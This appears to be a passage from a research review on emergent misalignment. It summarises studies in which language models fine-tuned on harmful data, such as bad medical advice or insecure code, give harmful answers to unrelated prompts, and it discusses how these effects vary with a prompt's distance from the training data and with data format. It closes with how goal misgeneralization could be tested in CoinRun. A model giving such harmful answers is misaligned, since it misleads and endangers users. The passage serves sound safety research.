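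In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They fine-tuned several models on harmful data and scored the models' answers to 822 prompts from real conversations. They also measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of answers to individual prompts, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that gave the strongest correlation.

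A model that had learned only "be harmful" should show no such correlation with distance. When Li and colleagues instructed models to act evil, the answers were more harmful on average, but the correlation was only −0.08. Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or from code to advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

They also found that different datasets sometimes produced different internal changes. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing instead the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. The fine-tuned models thus seem to have learned something broader than their training topic but narrower than a universal rule. Neither a preference for short rules nor one for weak rules predicts this without further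 assumptions about how the model represents its inputs.

Some of the reported effects may also come from the datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Differences in response length largely explained the quick recovery, which disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as "contested".

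No published study appears to have trained a system to favour weak goals and then measured goal misgeneralization. Bennett's experiments with generative models rewarded a wider range of outputs but included no unacceptable ones. A test in CoinRun would need to block different routes, then count both the wanted outcomes that an agent rejects and the unwanted ones it permits. The coin's position would also have to vary across training levels, because rewarding an agent for reaching a wider range of successful outcomes has no effect if the coin never moves.
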